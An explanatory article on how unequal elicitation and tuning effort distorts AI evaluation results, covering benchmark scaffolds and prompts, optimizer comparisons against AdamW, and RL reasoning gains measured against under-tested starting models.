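# How uneven elicitation effort distorts estimates of what AI can do

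## Why a capability score depends on effort

Researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The score depends on both the system and how hard the tester worked to get good results from it. The tester can reword the instructions, supply tools, train the system further, let it try several times or let it compute for longer. Researchers call this work elicitation. Elicitation effort is the amount of human work, computing and attempts that a tester uses on one system for one task.

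Elicitation techniques can improve results about as much as multiplying the computing used for training by five to twenty, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Testers seldom put the same effort into every system, and effort also differs between methods, tasks and years. A gap between two published scores can therefore come from differences in the systems, the effort, or both.

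### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmark results have changed opinion about the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a US defence agency's speech benchmark showed in 1987 that the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to about 25 years of weak interest and funding, until a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet revived both in 2012.

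The prompt is the text that the tester gives the model, including any instructions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond. Two tell the model to think step by step, and the other two only ask for the letter of the right answer. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but chance could explain that spread with so few questions. The wording therefore seems to matter little for recent models on simple question sets.

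Elicitation effort matters more when a model has to act in steps, as in repairing a computer program. For such tasks, testers put the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it act repeatedly. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a scaffold in which a model can open and change files, run the program and try again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of such an "agent" measures the harness and the model together. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

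Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; if they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plainest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold structure does not account for the whole gap. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold, but the data went against this.

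Post-training follows a model's general training on large amounts of text and teaches it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Without it, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more quiz questions instead of answering. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation still differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions.

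Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task. Testers usually measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a long one. A model might write 200 tokens before it answers, or it might write 50,000, check the result and start again. Many tests set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task. Companies that sell access to a model can also limit its tokens. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, but that several of the companies selling access to it set lower limits.

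The number of attempts a model gets is also part of elicitation effort. Suppose a model solves a task in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts, which testers call pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding in all three is 0.75³, or about 42%.

A baseline is the older method or model to which a new one is compared. For example, a researcher might train one model with a new method and another with the usual method, which is the baseline. If the researcher spends a month adjusting the new method but copies the baseline's settings from an earlier paper, they have not put equal effort into the two.

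### Splitting the difference between two scores

The score y(m, t, e) is model m's average over many runs of task t with effort e. Earlier work has also treated ability as relative to a budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for instance, sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them under a compute limit, and counts a task as feasible only if that probability is above a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Effort has many components, so no single number captures it. Below, "low" and "high" each refer to a complete recipe. Low effort might be a plain prompt and one attempt, and high effort a well-tuned scaffold, ten attempts and a large token budget.

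Now suppose a laboratory tests a new model at high effort and sets the result beside an old model's score at low effort. Adding and subtracting the new model's score at low effort splits the difference in two:

y(new, t, high) − y(old, t, low) = [y(new, t, low) − y(old, t, low)] + [y(new, t, high) − y(new, t, low)]

The observed difference in scores equals the difference between the models at low effort plus whatever the extra effort added to the new model's score.

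| | Low effort | High effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| New model | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Lead of the new model | 10 | 25 | |

The uneven comparison gives a lead of 80 − 40 = 40 points. The models differ by 10 points at low effort, and the extra effort adds the other 30. A matched comparison, which gives both models the same effort, shows a lead of 10 points at low effort and 25 at high effort, so the uneven comparison exaggerates the progress in this example.

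There are two matched figures because the new model gains more from effort than the old one does. If both had gained 15 points, the lead would be 10 at every level of effort, and an analyst could subtract the effect of effort. But the lead depends on effort, so a tester who gives both models the same low effort will report 10 points and miss the other 15. Beyond this hypothetical example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed token budgets can increasingly understate what newer models can do.

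The error can also run the other way. If testers put high effort into the old model and low effort into the new one, the new model appears 5 points worse. Something like this can happen in the first days after a release. Epoch AI found that companies selling access to open models served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Such faults lower a new model's score while testers are hurrying to rank it.

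Identical settings do not guarantee equal treatment either, because a prompt may suit one model and not another. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts masked the abilities of larger models on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that an instruction to be brief put the larger models ahead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' testing bodies, advises in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers always mark every model's answers by the same rules. How strictly they should also fix the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, since a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do".

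### What uneven effort puts in doubt

People use scores to judge which model or method is better, whether AI can do a task, and how fast AI is improving. Uneven elicitation effort can make each of these judgments wrong.

Rankings are the most obvious case. After several developers released models in the first days of September 2026, Marie (2026) observed in a commentator's newsletter, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, that on the published benchmarks alone Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for programming, above OpenAI's GPT-6 and far above Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that the comparison was so simple, because the developers had published very little about their harnesses, prompts and tools. Small leads are especially unreliable. Only a few points often separate the top places on programming leaderboards, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding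 evals* (2026) found that the test's computing set-up alone can produce larger differences.

Comparing AI models in unequal set-ups can still be useful. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. The scores compare the models if both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions. If each ran in a scaffold that its developer had tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, which may well be the right comparison for a customer choosing a product. It is a mistake, however, to read a result about systems as a result about models. Zhu and colleagues use the analogy of motor racing, where a faster lap does not show that the car has the better engine.

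Estimates of how fast AI is improving can be wrong if elicitation effort changes over the years. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, and that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 to 50%. To interpret such a trend, a reader needs to know whether the earlier and later tests allowed the same effort. If the old and new models in the table were a year apart, their scores could show a gain of 10, 25 or 40 points a year, depending on the effort given to each.

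Gains from effort need not all be removed from a capability trend. If users also spend more on each task as computing gets cheaper, a rising score partly reflects a real change in what AI can do in the world. But the trend should be labeled with the level of effort used, because the capability frontier, meaning the hardest tasks that any existing AI system can do at a given date, is well defined only at a stated level of effort.

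### Why a success proves more than a failure

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves a task with a given amount of effort, it can also solve it when more effort is available. A longer run sometimes makes an answer worse, but testers can still use the procedure that worked. If the model fails, it might still succeed with more effort or a better method.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much effort can change a score. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. Project Naptime, a later effort with a new scaffold, raised the same model's score to 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's reported score and its score with a stated larger effort, and here it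 was 95 points. Anyone who took 5% as the model's limit would have badly underestimated it. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that researchers have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release.

Some failures are caused by faulty tasks rather than by the model. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, even though the grading program checked only one location. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

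Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best. This seems right as a point about proof, but failures are still evidence. When several skilled teams have tried different methods with large budgets and the score has stopped rising, a further failure should lower one's estimate of what the model can do. A single failed run with a default prompt is much weaker evidence. A failure at a budget of $100 is also fair evidence about what known methods can elicit for $100. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, for the risk of human misuse, only abilities that humans can elicit matter.

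*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that an ability is absent, partially present or robustly present. A single success rules out absence but doesn't show that the ability is robust. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts has shown that it can solve it, but a business that needs the answer every time can't rely on it.

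### Leaked answers and lucky runs

More careful elicitation does not fix two other errors that distort scores. One is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recall. Contamination makes a model appear to have an ability that it may not show on new questions, whereas extra elicitation effort reveals an ability the model has. Even a comparison with perfectly matched effort is misleading if one model has seen the answers. The usual protection is to keep the questions or the answers private.

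A tester can cause a similar problem by adjusting prompts on the questions later used for scoring. The prompts then fit those questions, and part of the gain will not carry over to others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this reuse of questions one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The other error is selecting lucky results. Models give different outputs from run to run, so scores vary even when nothing else changes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. They found that a score from one run per task shifts by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise, and a developer who repeats a whole test and publishes the best result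 biases the score upward.

Reporting the best of several benchmark runs is easy to confuse with the legitimate use of several attempts. If a model writes five answers and picks one without access to the marks, the procedure would work equally well for a user, and the gain comes from effort. If the developer runs the benchmark five times and reports the highest total, no user can get the same gain, because choosing the best run requires the marks. Averaging over many runs removes most of the luck, but it cannot correct for a poor prompt or a small token budget, which lower the score on every run.

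## Training optimizers whose advantage shrank when the old method was tuned

Uneven effort can distort comparisons of training methods as well as finished models. The best-studied case concerns optimizers. Training a language model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, a little at a time so that the model predicts text better. An optimizer is the rule that calculates each adjustment. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for nearly a decade, and researchers keep proposing replacements that they report to be faster.

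Every optimizer has hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's parameters. Weight decay pulls the parameters back towards zero to keep them from growing too large. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each change. Finding good values for these settings, called tuning, takes many trial runs. Tuning affects an optimizer's results much as prompts and scaffolds affect a finished model's test results.

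Researchers usually report an optimizer's advantage as a speed-up. A 2× speed-up means the new optimizer reaches the same loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, with half the training data and so roughly half the computing. The savings could be large. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, note that general training on text took over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a leading model. Speed-ups also feed into estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Five successive 2× speed-ups would, if they multiplied, cut that computing 32-fold, but the cut would be only about 2.5-fold if each were really 1.2×.

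Poor tuning of the old method inflates a speed-up by a simple factor. Let D be the training data that each method needs to reach the same loss:

D(old, untuned) / D(new) = [D(old, untuned) / D(old, tuned)] × [D(old, tuned) / D(new)]

The reported speed-up over the untuned baseline is the speed-up that tuning alone would have given the old method, multiplied by the gain from the new optimizer. If tuning would have made the old method 1.6× faster, a reported 2× speed-up reflects a real gain of 1.25×.

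### Eleven optimizers, each with its own search

Many papers on new optimizers used an AdamW baseline with settings copied from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed speedups of about that size over AdamW for most of the new optimizers: 2× for Sophia, Muon, MARS and several others, and 1.4× for Soap.

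They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those in its original paper and listed possible values for every hyperparameter. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, tried each listed value, and accepted a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. In one search for AdamW, lengthening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263. This kind of search can miss a better combination that requires two changes at once, but it is far more thorough than copying a recipe.

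The full search took too much compute to run in every case. On the larger runs, the researchers searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the 1.2-billion-parameter models they used a formula fitted to 12 smaller cases to predict the settings. They checked the formula by running a full search for AdamW at the largest size with the usual amount of text, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

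No optimizer was more than 1.4× faster than the tuned baseline. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole update together, whereas AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately. These matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3× faster than AdamW on models with up to roughly half a billion parameters, but only about 1.1× faster at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, the advantage no longer showed up on ordinary benchmarks. After training on eight times the usual amount of text, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%.

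Wen and colleagues attribute many of the 2× claims to weak baselines, and the pattern of results supports them. The original Soap paper was one of the few whose researchers tuned the baseline separately, and its claimed speed-up of 1.4× came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. A tuned baseline can still mislead if the rest of the set-up is unusual, as happened with Sophia. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models under half a billion parameters.

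### Why identical settings are also unfair

The best settings differ even between similar optimizers, just as a prompt may suit one model and not another. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so testing both at either value would handicap one of them. On one model, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS. Researchers should therefore put equal effort into tuning each method rather than give every method the same settings.

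Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%, in estimated compute. A slightly poor learning rate can therefore create or hide a 1.4× speed-up.

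The result also depends on when the optimizers are compared. Researchers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as this happened. Someone who compares two runs halfway through may therefore pick the worse optimizer.

### Careful studies that still disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tried to tune every method properly, training 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 hours of processor time. They agreed that some newer optimizers beat AdamW, but at their largest scale AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues had found Muon and the other matrix-based methods ahead of MARS.

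Wen and colleagues think the main cause is batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most extensive experiments by Semenov and colleagues used about 16,000 to 131,000. Smaller batches make each update noisier, and AdEMAMix and MARS both work partly by averaging out that noise. Wen and colleagues probably used larger batches because they had 128 chips, which only large batches could use fully.

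This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. But MARS and AdEMAMix still led when the batch size reached a million tokens on a 720-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to tuning instead. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found in their own search that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better on a model of similar size.

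Semenov and colleagues also showed that inherited settings can change which optimizer does better. With settings common in popular training software, Soap beat AdamW on a model with 583 million parameters. After they raised the weight decay, let the learning rate fall further and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW beat Soap. So even the Soap paper's baseline, which looks good compared with the others, may have had room for improvement.

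Poor tuning can also make new optimizers look worse than they are. Qiu and colleagues had seen an earlier version of the results from Wen and colleagues, and suspected that the advantage faded on larger models because tuning the new methods there took too much compute. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead adjusted Muon by a rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at the largest size fell below 1.1×.

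That result weakens the case for a shrinking advantage. Wen and colleagues used a formula to predict settings for the largest models but checked it with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's predicted settings may have been worse than AdamW's. A limit of about 1.4× looks fairly reliable for models of this size, since two groups reached it with well-tuned baselines, but the drop to 1.1× is much less certain. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) still repeats an earlier finding that Muon is up to twice as efficient as AdamW.

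### Earlier attempts to count the cost of tuning

Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues argued in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2020) that a comparison of optimizers should state how much tuning each one received. They imagined one optimizer that gives the best result of all, but only within a narrow range of settings, and another that is slightly worse at its best but good at almost any setting. The first wins if the researcher can run hundreds of trials, but the second is likely to win if there are only a few.

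Their measure, expected quality at budget, captures this. For each optimizer and task, they ran many trials with randomly chosen settings and stored the results. They then repeatedly drew B results at random, kept the best from each draw, and averaged these. Plotting that average against B gives a curve of performance against tuning effort instead of a single score. Across nine tasks, the most reliable choice, even at large budgets, was Adam (the predecessor of AdamW) with only its learning rate tuned.

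*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) re-tested eight specialized image classification methods designed to learn from few images. On one small dataset, the standard method reached about 46% accuracy with typical default settings and about 58% with the best settings. When all the methods were tuned, the standard one beat seven of the eight specialized ones. Researchers later found faulty baselines in work on language-model reasoning too.

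Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, blamed part of the problem on a conflict of interest. The main evidence for a training method usually comes from the paper that introduces it, and the researchers who wrote that paper also control the baselines. Dahl and colleagues therefore built AlgoPerf, a public competition that measures how long each method takes to reach a set error on fixed hardware. Entrants must submit the range of settings to search along with the optimizer, and they get a limited number of trials. They can also enter a method that tunes itself, in which case the tuning counts towards its time. These rules favor methods that are easy to tune, which also have an advantage in practice.

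A competition can only enforce such rules on those who enter. Most researchers still choose their own baselines, often by copying published numbers.

### A physics baseline that was never meant as one

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, from sound waves to exploding stars, that researchers use to train neural networks to predict what happens next. Its creators published scores for four networks as examples. They had done little or no tuning and had stopped every run after 12 hours. Later papers copied the scores and treated them as if they showed what each type of network could do.

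Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, re-tuned one of the four baselines, a network called a Fourier neural operator. They kept the 12-hour limit and the same software library, and tried at most tens of settings on each dataset. Their network also took only one past frame of each simulation as input, while the originals took up to four. It still beat both published neural-operator baselines on 15 of 17 tasks.

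The gain varied widely between tasks. It was close to zero on several three-dimensional simulation tasks, but the error fell 22-fold on a sound-wave task and at least 75-fold on a fluid-mixing task. On the fluid-mixing task, all four published networks had errors above 10, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, so something had clearly gone wrong in the original training. Each new result comes from a single run, so chance could explain the small differences but hardly the large ones.

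The 12-hour limit still held the re-tuned networks back. Seven of the 17 runs reached it while their error was still falling. When Pincha and colleagues allowed 36 hours for the sound-wave task and searched again, the error dropped by a further factor of 4.7. Part of that gain came from a larger network that could not have trained enough in 12 hours.

Pincha and colleagues warn against reading these results as a victory for neural operators. They did not re-tune the two rival convolutional networks, which had received equally little attention from The Well's creators. On the sound-wave task, the re-tuned operator was still behind the best published score after 12 hours, but after 36 hours its error was about a third of that score. Someone who published only the second comparison could misleadingly claim a threefold improvement over the best known result, even though the rival network had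 received neither tuning nor extra time.

### When tuning explains little of the gain

Under-tuned baselines are common, but Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Automating ML for Science* that not every reported improvement is suspect. They gave AI agents 20 published scientific benchmarks, the best available model for each, eight powerful processors and 12 hours to improve the score. The strongest agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, improved on the starting models by 10.4% on average.

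To test whether ordinary tuning could explain this, they ran a restricted version on six benchmarks. The same agent had the same time and processors, but it could only use standard search programs to adjust the existing hyperparameters. It couldn't change the model's structure or loss function. The table compares the two versions and shows whether the original researchers had tuned the starting model.

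| Benchmark | Starting model already tuned? | Improvement, unrestricted agent (mean of four runs) | Improvement, tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
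| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. The gain on ATAT was too small for a meaningful fraction. DART-Eval and TIDMAD are the only two of these six benchmarks whose starting models had not already been tuned. This is consistent with tuning helping most on untuned models, although six benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern. Of the starting models for all 20 benchmarks, ten had already been tuned.

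A gain that tuning cannot reproduce can come from a new idea or from a stronger existing model. In two of its four runs on PFDelta, the agent made a substantial change by rewriting the training objective around the physical error that the benchmark measures. Those runs improved the score by about 65%, against roughly 30% for the other two. On Mars-Bench, most of the gain came from swapping in a stronger existing network. The original researchers had tuned their model, but they could have chosen a stronger one, and a hyperparameter search cannot detect that weakness in a baseline.

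## Reasoning gains measured against under-tested starting models

In research on reasoning, the baseline is often the same model before training. A team trains an existing language model further on mathematics problems and reports how much its score rose. If the team's tests understate what the starting model can do, the training looks more effective than it is.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, perhaps eight, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. After some hundreds of such steps, the researchers test the model on a benchmark such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and subtract the score it had before training.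 That difference has two parts:

reported gain = [score after − well-tested score before] + [well-tested score before − reported score before]

The second part is the starting model's elicitation gap, which a better prompt or better settings would have closed without any training. The gap can be large because many starting models are base models, which have had little or no post-training. A base model may solve a problem but fail to put its answer in the box that the marking program checks. Reinforcement learning soon teaches it to use the box.

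### Seven papers with low starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's starting score with the developer's official figure or with another group's standardized test, and found that most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. They suspected that the causes were poor choices of answer format, token limit and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of each token is).

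One of the seven papers caused surprise by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved when trained with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 with correct rewards. But the paper reported a starting score of 49.4%, while a standardized test put it at 64.3%, according to *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work by the chip company Graphcore. Another of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reported a large gain from training on a single problem. The table subtracts the standardized starting scores from the scores after training.

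| Model and training | Reported start | Standardized start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardized start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The random-rewards paper also reports that rewarding the model merely for using the answer box raised its score by 16.4 points. Only 1.5 of those points remain after the same correction.

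In some of the papers, the trained model did no better than the starting model when properly tested. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the review by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives two cases. One method rewarded the model for being confident, but the starting model, once it used the standard answer box, scored higher than the trained one on a set of school-level problems. Intuitor, a method that also relied on the model's own certainty, produced a trained model that did not beat the starting model's official score.

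The official score in the Intuitor case came from a prompt that included a few solved examples, which the trained model did not get. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fully fair, but they argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable demand of a new method, but the comparison doesn't show how the trained model would have scored with the same examples.

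### Would a better test raise both scores?

A commenter who checked some of the review's figures raised the more general objection that Chandak and colleagues had compared starting scores from one test set-up with trained scores from another. A better set-up might add 15 points to both scores, in which case the reported gain would be right. Finding out would require running the trained models under the better set-up too.

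The reviewers agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers' trained models had not been released. Their main point was the narrower one that if different settings alone can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. They accepted the commenter's suggestion that the papers had therefore given too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker charge than saying the conclusions were false.

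The standardized scores in the table come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested starting models and trained models under one set-up. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. None of the three came from the seven papers, but they show that this kind of training can add 12 to 15 points to the score of a properly tested starting model.

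They also make the commenter's alternative less likely. If the better set-up added 15 points to the 78.2% in the table's first row, that model would score about 93%, far above the 82.9% that Alibaba's instruction-tuned version reached in the same test. The model trained on one problem would score about 89%, against 74.7% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. It is more likely that the models had already learned from the training much of what a better set-up would have supplied.

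*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to the chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's question. Base Qwen models scored much worse with the template than without it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the template, most of its gain on MATH-500 only brought it back to the score it had already reached without the template. Similarly, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the follow-up to the random-reward paper, reported that a meaningless prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

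This evidence does not settle whether the smaller remaining gains, such as the 6.5 points for random rewards, are real. Settling that would require re-running the same trained models. The follow-up links to released models, so this should now be possible for that paper at least.

### Tests of thirty questions

Even a fair test set-up gives unreliable results if the benchmark is small. AIME'24, which is popular in this research, has 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, and AMC'23 has 40. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

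Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. Chance alone can produce a large spread. If a model had an independent 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 points. In practice the standard deviation is usually smaller, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. For one popular starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 4.8 points. Averaging ten runs divides that by √10, to about 1.5 points, and they recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

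Running a model more times doesn't remove the effect of its settings. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. The same model's score also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, much as fair comparisons of optimizers tune each method.

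They then re-tested nine models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the small DeepSeek model. Only one, DeepScaleR, was robustly better than the starting model across benchmarks. Two others improved on AIME'24 but much less on AIME'25, which suggests that they had overfitted to the older test. Two more had been trained to give shorter answers, so it isn't surprising that they didn't improve.

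Reinforcement learning did better on base models, where the gains were often statistically significant but usually smaller than those from Alibaba's own instruction tuning. The small DeepSeek model had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

### Two software faults in a shared baseline

A baseline can also be weak because something went wrong during training. The standard recipe for a reasoning model starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning. From 2025, several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages, and reported that these beat the standard recipe.

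*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two faults in the software behind many of the baselines. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into portions, calculates the change that each portion calls for, and adds these changes up before adjusting the model. After a September 2024 update to DeepSpeed, a widely used package, one memory-saving mode used only the first portion's result to adjust the model and dropped the rest without warning.

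The other fault gave every portion equal weight, regardless of its length. Suppose one portion has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty software would calculate 1.5.

Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults separately and together on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With both faults present, supervised fine-tuning averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. Repairing only the averaging fault raised this to 49.1, repairing only the lost portions raised it to 53.4, and repairing both raised it to 54.0. Separate software without either fault gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed-policy methods ran on software that the DeepSpeed fault did not affect, so that fault weakened only the baselines.

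Poor baseline settings had a similar effect for one of the new methods, SRFT. Its developers trained their supervised fine-tuning baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of what other teams used and a batch size twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that baseline, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the settings used elsewhere. Using those settings reduced SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

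The next table gives the ranking after correction, as average scores on mathematics benchmarks (six for Qwen, five for Llama).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (corrected) | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuning only (corrected) | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
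| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |

The standard recipe has an extra stage, so it could have scored higher because it used more computing. Limozin and colleagues checked this by cutting its reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50. The shorter version still scored 55.6 on Qwen, using about half as much computing as LUFFY and less than half as much as ReLIFT.

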